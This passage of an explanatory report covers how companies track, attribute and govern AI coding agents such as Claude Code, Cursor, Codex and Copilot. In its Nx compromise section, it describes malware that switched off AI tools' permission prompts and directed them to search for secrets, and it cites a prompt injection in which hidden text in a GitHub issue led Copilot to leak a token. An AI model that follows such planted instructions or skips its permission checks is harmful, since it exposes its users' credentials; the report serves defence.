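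Claude Code and Cursor use the same name for the commit field but record different sets of commits in it. Claude Code fills it in when the agent successfully runs `git commit` in a shell. Cursor fills it in when a cloud agent pushes a commit to GitHub, but never for a commit made in its editor or terminal. Cursor may therefore have contributed to a commit that doesn't appear in its records.

#### Matching people

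By default, Claude Code's `user.id` field identifies an installation rather than a person. It contains a random identifier that Claude Code stores in a file in the user's home folder, so a developer with a laptop and a desktop has two values, and deleting one of the files creates a third. If the company routes sessions through Anthropic's gateway, the field instead contains the person's identifier from the company's sign-in system. A count of distinct `user.id` values could therefore mix people and installations.

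All four vendors know developers' email addresses, but an address can change or pass to someone else. Cursor warns that the address in its audit log isn't unique and advises against using it as a stable key. It saves the address at the time of the event and doesn't update it later, so a developer whose address changes in October appears as two people in that year's log. If a new employee later receives her old address, the log shows both people's events under the same address.

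The usual solution is a table that gives each employee one permanent number and lists that person's account identifiers in every product, with the dates when each was valid. Cursor's telemetry uses the same account identifier as its list of team members, which a company can download.

A company can also use a standard setting, `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`, to add its own employee numbers to Claude Code's records, including those from sessions that use API keys or Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* describes the same setting for Codex's metrics, and a test would show whether the numbers also appear in Codex's logs. The setting doesn't work for Cursor because Cursor's servers create the records.

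Some records don't identify a person. Cursor's cloud agent records have no user fields when a team's API key or a service account starts the agent. Kovrr points out that when several agents share a credential, joining the records can support only a list of possible people.

#### Matching sessions and putting events in order

No identifier links a developer's sessions across products, so an investigator usually has to match them by person, repository and time. That works if the developer used one tool after another, but if two agents were working in the same folder at once, the investigator can't tell from the times alone which of them changed a file.

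A trace identifier can link the records of two programs when one starts the other. With tracing on, Claude Code passes the identifier to the shell commands it runs, and a non-interactive Claude Code session accepts an identifier from the script that launched it. Interactive sessions ignore identifiers passed to them, and Cursor's logs have no field for one. This method therefore works better for automated jobs than for a developer who switches between windows.

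Event numbers alone can't reliably order the events even within one session. Claude Code numbers its events with `event.sequence`, but the count restarts at zero with each new process. Suppose a developer's morning session produces events 0 to 41, and she resumes it in a new process after lunch, producing events 0 to 12. All 55 events have the same `session.id`, so sorting them by number would place the first command of the afternoon beside the first command of the morning. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the number only to order events with the same timestamp.

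A session's identifier can also change partway through. In Claude Code, the `/clear` command empties the conversation and starts a new `session.id`, but the event numbers continue. Cursor's subagents get their own conversation identifiers. Grok Bot's identifier covers the bot itself, so months of unrelated tasks can share one value.

Cursor may send a log record more than once, and it can deliver a long turn's records well after the events they describe. An investigator should remove duplicates using `cursor.event.id` and sort the records by their timestamps rather than by when they arrived.

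### A secret in a commit

Suppose a scanner finds a live key for a payment service in a commit at 16:10. The key is in `config/billing.py`, and the commit's author is a developer called Dana. Someone should replace the key first. The security team then wants to know how the key got there, so that they can prevent another leak.

Dana used Codex from 09:30 to 10:15, Cursor's editor from 13:00 to 14:20 and Claude Code from 15:20 to 15:45. The company exports telemetry from all three. It has turned on tool details and repository names in Claude Code, and it leaves conversation content off in Cursor. Searching for the commit's identifier finds this event (the values are invented):

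```json
{
  "event.name": "tool_result",
  "event.timestamp": "2026-12-02T15:42:07Z",
  "session.id": "b41d...",
  "user.email": "dana@example.com",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "success": "true",
  "vcs.repository.url.full": "https://github.com/example-org/billing",
  "vcs.ref.head.revision": "9f3c2ab..."
}
```

| Join | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a Claude Code session | Succeeds | Both contain the commit's identifier |
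| Claude Code session to Dana | Succeeds | She signed in with her work account |
| Commit to a Codex session | Guesswork | Codex edited a file with the same path about six hours earlier |
| Commit to a Cursor session | Fails | The records show that Dana used Cursor, but not on which files |
| The leaked line to whatever wrote it | Fails | No record links a line of code to a session |

The exact match shows only that Claude Code ran `git commit`, and a commit can include every change in the folder, whichever tool made it. Claude Code's own events include no edit to `config/billing.py` that afternoon. Claude Code could have run a script that changed the file without naming it, but it more likely committed a line that was already there.

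Codex is a plausible source. Its 09:48 event contains a patch to `config/billing.py`, but its records don't include the repository name, and Dana has two projects with a file at that path. Comparing the secret in the patch with the key should have settled the matter, but the company's filter replaced the secret with "[REDACTED]" before the event reached the SIEM. The investigator can see only that Codex wrote a secret to a file at that path.

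A filter that replaced each secret with a keyed hash, a code computed from the secret and a private value, would have preserved this link, because the same secret would always produce the same code. The investigator could have computed the code for the leaked key and searched the SIEM for that code without the key appearing there.

Cursor can't be ruled in or out. Its logs of model requests show a conversation under Dana's account in the early afternoon. The edits appear only in a metric that has no conversation identifier or file names. Logging of tool I/O was off, and even with it on, the export would have omitted code completion and inline edits. No product records what Dana typed or pasted herself.

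At this point, Dana is probably the quickest source of information. Her laptop may also hold local transcripts that fill some of the gaps, but the team would have to copy them before the products delete them.

The search would have missed even the one exact match if the team had "squashed" the branch when merging it and the scanner had reported the resulting commit. Squashing, which many teams do, combines a branch's commits into a new one with a new identifier, so the investigator would have had to trace it back through the pull request. Delay would also limit the investigation, because records can be compared only for the period they all cover. A company that keeps telemetry for six months and cloud logs for 90 days can compare the two only for the last 90 days.

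The agents' telemetry also can't show whether anyone has used the leaked key. Kovrr separates records of intent, which show what an agent tried to do, from records of effect, such as cloud audit logs, which show what changed. It cites RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led Copilot to leak an access token. According to Kovrr, Copilot's record of that step looked like any other branch checkout. The relevant evidence for Dana's key is in the payment service's logs.

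### Adapters

An adapter is a program that reads a vendor's events and rewrites them with common names, so that one query can cover several products. Consider a decision event from Claude Code:

```json
{
  "event.name": "tool_decision",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "decision": "accept",
  "source": "config"
}
```

An adapter that keeps only OpenTelemetry's standard fields would produce this:

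```json
{
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "Bash",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "toolu_01"
}
```

The conversion keeps the tool and the identifier but drops the approval, because the conventions have no field for it. A better adapter keeps the original fields beside the new ones. *OpenInference instrumentation for Codex CLI/SDK telemetry*, a software package, stores them under names that begin with `codex.original`. By default, it still leaves out the results of tool calls, redacts sensitive patterns in prompts, and cuts off values at a length of 4,096. If someone turns on tool results, this limit will often remove the end of a long output, where error messages tend to be.

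Adapters can also add to the confusion over names. That package, for example, can store the provider as `llm.provider`, a name from another set of conventions called OpenInference. A company that uses it alongside Claude Code and a newer OpenTelemetry product would have three names for the same field.

Adapters for Cursor mostly rely on hooks instead of converting its export. SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, recommends hooks because Cursor's export requires the Enterprise plan and includes no traces. An open-source program works on any plan and turns the hooks' events into traces that can show tool use by repository and branch. Last9, another monitoring vendor, offers a similar adapter that records the user, the repository and an identifier for each tool call. Either adapter would have given the company a better chance of connecting Cursor to Dana's commit.

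The SigNoz adapter creates one trace for each turn of the conversation, while the Last9 adapter creates one for each session. A company that switches between them will therefore see its trace counts change sharply even if its developers work exactly as before.

An update to a coding tool can break an adapter, most obviously by renaming a field, though Cursor promises notice before it renames or removes one. Problems with new fields are harder to notice, because an adapter that copies only a fixed list of fields will ignore them. Cursor's documentation of 24 August ruled out exporting prompts. By mid-November, the export could include prompts, responses and the contents of tool calls, and an adapter from August would probably have dropped all three.

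Changes in meaning are the hardest to notice because the names stay the same. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code used `user_reject` both when a person refused a command and when the permission request itself failed. It now labels those failures `config`. The number of recorded refusals would drop after the update even if developers refused as many commands as before. During a gradual rollout, the same value would mean different things on different laptops. The adapter needs the product's version to interpret the value, so it should keep that field on every record.

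Kovrr advises companies to pin the version of the conventions that their alerts depend on. Storing the original events for a while also makes sense, so that a corrected adapter can reprocess them. After every update, a company can run the same short session in each product, with one approved command, one refused command and one commit. Checking that all three still appear in the common format can catch many breakages.

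### Security schemas and attribution formats

Security teams already have a common format for events from different vendors, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). It defines classes of event, such as a sign-in or a program starting, with fixed fields for each. An agent's shell command can fit one of the general classes, but a company has to add its own fields for the prompt, the session and the approval. Another company will probably choose different fields.

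A proposal to give OCSF its own AI event classes opened in February 2025, and Kovrr found that it had closed with nobody assigned and no code submitted. A proposal for OpenTelemetry to cover agents' tasks, actions and teams opened in August 2025 and was still open a year later, also with no code attached. On that evidence, neither project was close to a standard record of what an agent did and who allowed it.

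Attribution formats are meant to connect a line of code to the session that wrote it, the join that failed completely in Dana's case. In Agent Trace, for example, which Cursor published as a draft in early 2026, each record links a range of lines in a file to a conversation and a model. If Codex and Cursor had both written such records, the investigator could have looked up the leaked line directly.

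Neither Cursor's documentation for its OpenTelemetry export nor Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code yet lists Agent Trace. A company that wants line-level attribution would therefore have to collect Agent Trace records separately and confirm that every tool it uses produces them. If only some tools did, the investigator couldn't tell whether Dana had pasted the key by hand or an agent that doesn't support the format had written it, because neither would leave an attribution record.

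## How does an organisation find the agents it does not know about?

The search for the source of Dana's leaked key covered only the three products that send records to her company. If she had also used an agent through a personal subscription, the SIEM would have had no record of it. A vendor's console lists only the people and activity in the customer's own account, so an agent used outside that account doesn't appear there, even if it runs on a company laptop and edits company code.

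Agents can run outside an organisation's account in many ways. A developer can sign in with a personal account or use an API key that belongs to another organisation. An extension can add a second vendor's agent to an approved editor. Open-source agents such as Aider let developers supply their own key or run a model on their own machine, so there may be no vendor console. A build system can start an agent on a machine that exists for only a few minutes.

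One agent can also start another from the command line. The first product's records may show that command, but the second agent's session belongs to whichever account that agent uses. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes that the resulting commit doesn't identify the model, tools or MCP servers behind it. Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, a software supply-chain company, propose a signed record that can link each session to the one that started it. Their paper describes the design but doesn't report any results from using it.

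### How common is unapproved use?

The available figures come mostly from surveys by companies that sell security or code-checking products. Sonar's *Shadow AI is already writing your code* reports that 35% of developers reach AI coding tools through personal accounts. The share was 52% for ChatGPT and 17% for GitHub Copilot. The survey covered 1,149 professional developers in October 2025, according to Voronoi (2026). Some respondents were self-employed, so the share within companies may be lower. A personal account may also be approved, since some employers reimburse staff for subscriptions.

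Cycode (2025) surveyed over 400 security chiefs and practitioners and announced that 81% of organisations "lack visibility" into their use of AI. Help Net Security's *AI is rewriting how software is built and secured* describes the same result as 19% having complete visibility, so the 81% appears to include organisations that can see most of their AI use as well as those that can see none.

In March 2026, UserEvidence surveyed 831 software engineers and operations staff for Black Duck, another security vendor. CyberMaterial reports that 97% used AI coding tools and 30% had formal oversight policies. Without a policy, it is hard to say which tools are unapproved.

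These surveys asked people about their tools and didn't inspect any computers. Some of the best device data comes from an attack.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is an open-source build system whose packages had about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own incident report, that the attackers hid commands in the title of a pull request. A faulty GitHub workflow ran the commands, which let the attackers steal the token Nx used to publish its packages. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours.

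When a developer installed one of these versions, a script searched the computer for credentials and uploaded them to a new public repository under the developer's GitHub account. The script also looked for command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, the script turned off the tool's permission prompts and instructed the tool to search for sensitive files. The tools ran under the victims' AI accounts, so the attackers didn't need their own. A vendor's console would presumably have shown such a session as the developer's own work.

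Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analysed leaked data from over a thousand victims and found that about half had at least one of the three AI tools and about 15% had two or more. GitGuardian (2025) found an AI tool on 33% of compromised systems. The companies used different samples, and neither explains the gap. The script didn't look for Codex, Cursor or Copilot, so the share of victims with any coding agent was probably higher. Neither company reports whether employers had approved the tools.

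The AI search mostly failed. GitGuardian found that the AI tool wrote the requested list of files on only 95 of 366 targeted systems (26%). According to Wiz, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Some tools had no working credentials, and some copies of Claude needed the developer's approval to skip permission checks.

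The files that the AI tools helped to steal contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked over 2,000. Ordinary code took most of the secrets by reading tokens directly, so a company that had banned every AI tool would still have lost most of them.

The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. Wiz notified over 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected. Much of the evidence was in developers' own GitHub accounts, which company logs don't cover.

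#### Why a list of agents mattered

A company responding to the attack could use a list of software packages to find which computers had installed a malicious version of Nx. It also needed to know which of those computers had an AI tool that the script could use. Suppose 60 laptops had installed Nx and 20 of them had such a tool. With a list of agents, the security team could go straight to those 20 to save the agents' transcripts and replace the AI tools' credentials, instead of having to examine all 60.

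Speed mattered because some of the evidence was temporary. In its security advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, Nx told users to look for `/tmp/inventory.txt`, a list of files that the malware had probably read. Many computers clear the `/tmp` folder when they restart. A missing file also didn't prove that a computer was safe, because the script's own search for credentials didn't depend on an AI tool.

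Most of the secrets in the AI-selected files were for AI services and cloud platforms. A company can cancel a key in its own account. If the key is in a developer's personal account, the company has to know that the account exists and ask the developer to cancel the key.

#### What has changed since

Nx no longer uses a stored token to publish packages. Releases must now come from its build pipeline, and a person must approve each one with a second authentication factor. These changes protect only Nx, and attackers have continued to target other projects. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counted three large incidents by the end of October 2025, including the Nx compromise, that together affected more than 500 npm packages.

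Security vendors have also started selling tools that look for coding agents on computers. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that its Defender security software could find more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers on managed Windows and macOS devices.

### Software on devices

A general software inventory lists the programs installed on a company's computers. It can miss a command-line agent in a developer's home folder or an extension inside an editor, and it usually doesn't show which account a tool uses. Products built to find agents look in more of these places, but they recognise only certain tools.

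Microsoft's documentation for Defender's discovery feature lists Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini's command-line tool and several open-source agents. It doesn't list Amazon Q, one of the three tools that the Nx malware looked for. The list of supported extensions covers VS Code but doesn't mention JetBrains' editors.

Microsoft's announcement includes macOS, but its setup instructions require Windows. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) also described the feature in June as a preview for Windows, with release expected in the second half of the year. Mac coverage could matter a great deal, because 85% of the infected systems in GitGuardian's Nx data ran macOS. A company with Macs can test it by installing a known agent on one and checking whether the agent appears in the inventory.

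Microsoft also requires a Plan 2 licence and Defender Antivirus in active mode, which may exclude computers that use another company's antivirus. Defender creates one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent, so if a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows one agent. The inventory can show how many people have a tool but not how many sessions they run.

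GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a scanner that reads agents' configuration files. The scanner collects the email address of each subscription, which separates company accounts from personal ones, and reports whether GitGuardian's hooks are in place. It runs on a schedule, so it could miss a tool that someone installs and removes between scans. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes a product that identifies personal accounts session by session. Neither vendor's description gives an error rate.

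#### MCP configurations

The same scans can list the MCP servers in each agent's configuration files, which shows what outside tools and data the agent can reach. These files can also contain credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025.

An MCP configuration file can reveal an agent that the organisation didn't know about. For example, a `.cursor/mcp.json` file on the laptop of someone without a company Cursor licence suggests that the person has tried Cursor. The file doesn't prove that an agent ever used the servers it lists, but GitGuardian's scanner can check this by reconstructing past MCP calls from the agents' transcripts. A scan of local files can miss connectors that a developer set up on the vendor's website.

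### Sign-ins, network traffic and bills

A company's sign-in system records which employees use it to open each connected product. These records can reveal a team that uses a tool nobody told the security department about, but they don't cover personal accounts or API keys. They are also a poor measure of how often people use a tool, because users can stay signed in for weeks. For cloud agents, GitHub's list of apps with access to the company's repositories is often more useful, because these agents usually need that access to work.

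Network logs show which addresses a computer contacts, so a connection to `api.anthropic.com` suggests that someone is using Claude. The logs don't normally show whether the account is personal. A developer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock connects to Amazon instead, and a model running on the laptop itself may produce no outside traffic. Laptops used at home may also bypass the company's network. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) mentions research that goes further and identifies coding agents from encrypted traffic.

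Bills and expense claims can reveal subscriptions that a team bought with a company card, but not free plans or anything that developers pay for themselves. Lists of API keys in the vendors' developer consoles and the company's cloud accounts are particularly useful for finding agents in build systems. A key with regular usage and no known owner is worth investigating.

Comparing a device scan with a vendor's usage records can reveal more than either does alone. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators export Codex usage for each user and surface. If a scan finds Codex on a laptop whose owner doesn't appear in that export, the owner either hasn't used the tool recently or uses it through another account or an API key.

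### Traces in repositories

Agents often leave traces in the code they change, even when they run on a computer that the organisation can't inspect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace and checked samples by hand. The table shows how often a detection was correct.

| Trace | Example | Correct, October 2025 data | Correct, April 2026 data |
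|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A commit by Devin's account | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 75% | 90.5% |
| The tool's name after the author's | "(aider)" | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | Not checked | 92% |

Each percentage is based on 38 to 95 examples, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Some of the false matches were people named Claude.

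A search can be highly accurate and still miss most of an agent's work. In the October data, searching for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. The true number could be higher, because agents can also make commits without leaving any mark.

Codex also shows up mostly in pull requests, while Claude Code shows up mostly in commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by agents. AIDev contained 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but their own search found only 843 Codex commits. For Claude Code, the figures were 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They attribute the difference to squashed merges, which can erase the agent's name from the final commit. A company that searches only its commits could therefore find many by Claude Code and wrongly conclude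 that nobody uses Codex.

A count of zero can also mean that the search used the wrong pattern. Khosravani and Mockus found no commits by Cursor, while Ghaleb reports that the committer name `cursoragent` appears in 92.5% of Cursor's pull requests in AIDev.

Configuration files show that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not that anyone used the agent. Of 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files, 63.6% also had commits with Claude's marks. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), which covers tools from five vendors, found commits co-authored by AI in 3,392 of 4,738 configured repositories (72%). The remaining projects may use agents that leave no mark, or may not use agents. Some projects also use agents without having configuration files, so *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched repositories without these files for "silent adopters".

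A search by account name can miss agents because some work under a developer's own name. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) accepts an account name as evidence only if the vendor clearly controls the account. Otherwise, it uses text that the agent produces, such as a link to the session. This text can also mislead, because one agent sometimes quotes another.

#### When the marks are missing

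Developers can turn off some of these marks. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) therefore tried to recognise agents by their habits, such as how they write commit messages. Its method achieved an F1 score of 97.2%, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found. But the test assumed that each pull request came from one of five known agents, whereas a company usually doesn't know whether an agent was involved.

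Ghaleb's later study, AgenTag, tested that harder problem. It removed the agents' names, links and standard text from 33,580 pull requests by the same five agents and compared them with 6,618 that AIDev labels as human. AgenTag separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89. The score was 0.81 in a stricter test that used only titles and descriptions, with different repositories for training and testing. At least 5% of the pull requests labelled human mentioned AI help, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct classifications.

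When identifying the agent from text with the marks removed, AgenTag scored 0.98 for Codex but only 0.45 for Claude Code. Restoring the marks raised the Claude Code score to 0.72.

These scores aren't good enough to justify accusing a developer of breaking a rule. Suppose a company has 1,000 pull requests, undisclosed agents wrote 100 of them, and the detector classifies 81% of each group correctly. It would catch 81 of the agent-written pull requests but also flag 171 of the 900 written by people, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. A detector like this can still help the company decide which teams to ask about their tools.

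### Which method finds which agent?

No single method covers every case. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of unknown agent.

| Unknown agent | Where to look first | What can still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account on a company laptop | Device scan that reads the account's email address | The scanner doesn't recognise the tool |
| Personal account on the developer's own computer | Commit messages and pull requests | The developer removes the marks, or the agent only reads code |
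| Agent in a build system | Workflow files, API keys and cloud bills | The key belongs to an account outside the company |
| Editor extension | Device scan | The scanner doesn't support that editor |
| Open-source agent with a local model | Device scan | There is no subscription, bill or traffic to an AI vendor |
| Agent started by another agent | The first agent's command records | The first product doesn't record commands |

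A company can estimate how many agents it is still missing by comparing the results of two detection methods. Suppose a device scan finds 80 agents, network logs show 50, and 40 appear in both. The scan found 40 of the 50 agents in the network logs, or 80%. If it found the same share of all agents, the total would be about 100. The two methods together found 90, which leaves about ten unknown.

This estimate assumes that an agent missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other list. An agent on a developer's own laptop at home would probably be missing from both lists, so the true number is likely to be higher.

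### What an inventory entry should contain

Each entry in the inventory should describe one tool on one surface under one account, because the policy and the records depend on all three. If Dana uses Claude Code on the same laptop with both a work account and a personal one, she needs two entries. Here is one for her work account, with invented values:

| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Dana, payments team, employee 20817 | Staff directory |
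| Tool and version | Claude Code 2.1.290 | Device scan |
| Surface | Terminal on laptop LT-0412 | Device scan |
| Account | dana@example.com, in the company's Enterprise organisation | Agent's configuration |
| Credentials | Claude sign-in; GitHub token no. 5518, which can write to `billing` | Vendor and GitHub records |
| MCP servers | Company documents, support tickets | MCP configuration |
| Repositories | `example-org/billing` | Telemetry |
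| Policy in force | Console settings; file on the laptop skipped | `/status` command |
| Log destination | Company's collector; last event 4 December 2026, 16:20 | Collector |
| Last seen | 4 December 2026 (first seen 9 February 2026) | Device scan and telemetry |

The policy field should record what the tool actually applies, which may differ from what the company intended. In this example, Claude Code has skipped the laptop's policy file, as it did in the earlier case of the lost `.env` rule. The time of the last event shows whether records still reach the collector, which the collector's address alone does not show.

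The credentials field should identify each token or key without containing the secret itself. Otherwise, anyone who stole the inventory could reach everything the agents can.

Agents in build systems need a slightly different entry. Their machines may last only a few minutes, so the entry should describe the workflow that starts the agent and name the team that maintains that workflow as the owner. If one agent starts another, the second agent's entry needs an extra field that identifies the first. Kainan and Hershman make the owner and the tool's version mandatory in their proposed records, but leave the parent session optional.

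When a scan first finds an agent, most fields in its record will be empty. The record should distinguish "unknown" from "none", because an agent with no MCP servers is a smaller concern than one whose servers nobody has checked. Finding the owner is usually the first step, since that person can often supply the missing details.

When a developer removes a tool, the company should mark the entry as closed and keep it. Someone investigating an attack like the one on Nx needs to know which agents were on a laptop on the day of the attack, including any the developer has since removed.

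## Would a single tool, or one vendor's console, solve the problem?

An inventory shows a company how many products it has to govern. The company could then reduce the work by allowing only one product, or by running several vendors' agents through one vendor's console.

### Standardising on one product

With one approved product, the security team writes each rule once. The three rules compared earlier, on secret files, pushes and MCP servers, need twelve translations across four products but three for one. The team also has one record format to learn, one contract to negotiate and one vendor's documentation to recheck after updates. It can spend some of the saved time on testing, which would have caught the lost `.env` rule.

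Using a single product makes a rule consistent, but that product may lack a control the company needs. Copilot, for example, has no documented setting to ban reads of `.env` files.

Parts of one product can also have separate policy systems. A company that uses only Claude Code still needs console settings for sessions in Anthropic's cloud and a device policy for Cowork. Copilot gained a similar split on 17 November 2026, when GitHub announced a preview of sign-in to Copilot's terminal version through Entra, Microsoft's system for company accounts. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* explains that developers with a Copilot licence from their company work under its GitHub plan, while some customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence can use the same program without a GitHub account. For those customers, Microsoft 365 settings control which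 models they can use and how much. Two developers could therefore run the same tool under different administrators' settings.

#### Developers who keep the old tool

Standardising on one tool changes which tools the company approves, but developers may keep using the others. Suppose a company records all of its 1,000 weekly sessions, 700 in Claude Code and 300 in Cursor, and then cancels Cursor. Developers move 200 of the Cursor sessions to Claude Code and run the other 100 on personal subscriptions. The share of sessions the company records falls from 100% to 90%, and nothing in Anthropic's console shows the loss. If the company had never recorded its Cursor sessions, the same change would have raised the share from 70% to 90%. Standardising helps most where the records of the cancelled product were poor and developers are willing to switch.

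A company can also block other products on the computers it manages. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that Defender and Intune, its device-management software, would let companies find and block unmanaged agents on Windows. The first was OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Copilot's terminal version and Claude Code were to follow. These blocks don't affect a developer's own computer, so the company still needs the detection methods described in the previous section.

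#### The cost of giving up the other tools

Some developers would lose the tool that suits their work best. This loss is hard to measure because the surveys show which tools developers use and like, but not how much slower they work with their second choice.

The market also changes too quickly for a permanent choice. A company that standardised in spring 2025 would probably have passed over Claude Code, which became the most widely used of the four within a year. A company that standardises can reduce this problem by signing short contracts and letting a small team test alternatives under a proper policy.

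### Dependence on one supplier

A supplier's models can become unavailable for reasons its customers can't control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A company that had standardised on Claude Code and relied on those models would have had to use less capable ones for 19 days.

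Customers of Copilot and Cursor can change models without changing products. That helps if a model becomes unavailable, but not if the product itself fails, becomes more expensive or gets a new owner. A second product protects against more of these problems, though two American suppliers can still face the same political risk. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

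A backup product is useful only if the company has already configured it. If a company buys Codex on the day it loses access to Claude Code, developers may start work before anyone has written the requirements or set up the logs. To avoid this, the company has to keep a second product's policy and records working all year, which is much of the work that standardising would save.

Shared formats could make switching easier. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard for plugins that work in any compatible agent. A plugin bundles MCP servers with "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of task. GitHub published the standard on 6 August with AWS, Cursor's maker Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. Anthropic isn't among the companies GitHub names. The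 standard makes skills and tool connections portable, but a company that changes products still has to rewrite its permission rules and logging settings.

Using one main product and one configured backup is a reasonable compromise for many companies. In the earlier example, that reduces the number of translations from twelve to six.

### GitHub's console for several vendors' agents

Agent HQ is GitHub's name for running Claude and Codex on its site alongside Copilot. Administrators manage these agents from the AI Controls page.

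GitHub first offered the page in October 2025 to every GitHub Enterprise Cloud customer that used Copilot, according to *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview*. The preview gathered AI policies in one place, listed agent sessions from the last 24 hours and added fields about agents to the audit log. Its list of permitted MCP servers worked only in the test version of VS Code.

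GitHub made the console generally available in February 2026, although the MCP list stayed in preview. According to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*, administrators could now search for a particular agent's sessions, including those of other vendors' agents. GitHub also removed the session list's 1,000-record limit. A company could give its AI administrators access to the console without making them owners of the enterprise account. In March, GitHub added filters for a session's status, its repository and the person who started it, according to its *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters*.

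#### What the console unifies

Suppose Dana assigns one GitHub issue to Claude and another to Codex. Both sessions appear in the same list, which an administrator can filter by Dana's name or the `billing` repository. In the audit log, the field `actor_is_agent` marks an agent's actions, while `user` and `user_id` identify the person it acted for. The `agent_session.task` event records when a session starts, finishes or fails. The company doesn't need an adapter or a table of account identifiers to connect the two agents' sessions to Dana. GitHub says both agents also have the same security protections as Copilot's cloud agent.

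If Dana runs Claude Code in her terminal, that session isn't in the list. Claude Code normally pushes with her credentials, so GitHub would presumably record the push as hers. The console therefore brings together only the agents that run on GitHub, which may be a small share of a company's sessions.

#### Turning agents off

Suppose someone hides malicious instructions in several GitHub issues, and an administrator turns off Copilot's cloud agent so that no agent will follow them. Claude and Codex can still work on those issues until the administrator turns off each one through its own policy. Even then, GitHub's policies cover those agents only on its website, so developers can still ask Claude Code or Codex on a laptop to read the same issues.

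Agents can also run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as tests. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes a feature that gives these agents read-only access by default and makes changes through separate jobs with limited permissions. These protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows that give an agent direct write permission. To stop every agent in an emergency, an administrator should therefore check the workflow files as well as the AI Controls page.

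#### Later additions mostly concern Copilot

Since March, GitHub has added managed settings, session streaming and, in November, the `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` setting. KBY Technologies explains that this setting can stop Copilot from loading skills, custom agents, hooks, MCP servers and certain extensions that developers set up individually, and require them to come from a plugin or managed settings. The plugin can come from anywhere unless the administrator also sets `strictKnownMarketplaces`. These additions give a company much more control over Copilot, but they don't apply to Claude Code or Codex in a terminal.

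### GitLab, Microsoft and ServiceNow

GitLab, a code-hosting company that competes with GitHub, puts its newest controls in its own MCP server, which agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can use to read and change code, tasks and merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests). GitLab fully released the server in version 19.5 on 15 October 2026, according to InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026).

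Since version 19.4, GitLab has let group owners set its MCP server to always allow a tool, ask first or always deny it. At first, the agent's client software had to enforce a denial, so a badly configured client could ignore it. From version 19.6, released on 19 November, GitLab's server enforces the rules and hides denied tools from the agent, as KIberblick's *GitLab 19.6* (2026) reports. This enforcement is in beta and requires a paid plan. Customers who run their own GitLab servers also have to turn on two switches that are off by default.

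Version 19.6 also creates an audit event, on every plan, for each action an agent takes through the MCP server. The event records the person, action, resource and time, with a label that distinguishes the agent's actions from those the person took directly. The label and the rules cover only actions that pass through the MCP server. An agent that runs `git push` in a terminal bypasses that server, so a company that denies a tool in GitLab also has to limit what the developer's ordinary credentials can do.

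GitLab can also run Claude Code and Codex on its own platform. According to GitLab's *External agents*, a project's maintainer has been able to enable these agents directly in a project since version 18.10, so a company that wants central approval should check who has that role. A broader product, Governance for Agents, would add identity, policy and approval controls around each agent action, but it was still in private beta when SecurityBrief UK described it in June 2026.

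#### Microsoft Agent 365

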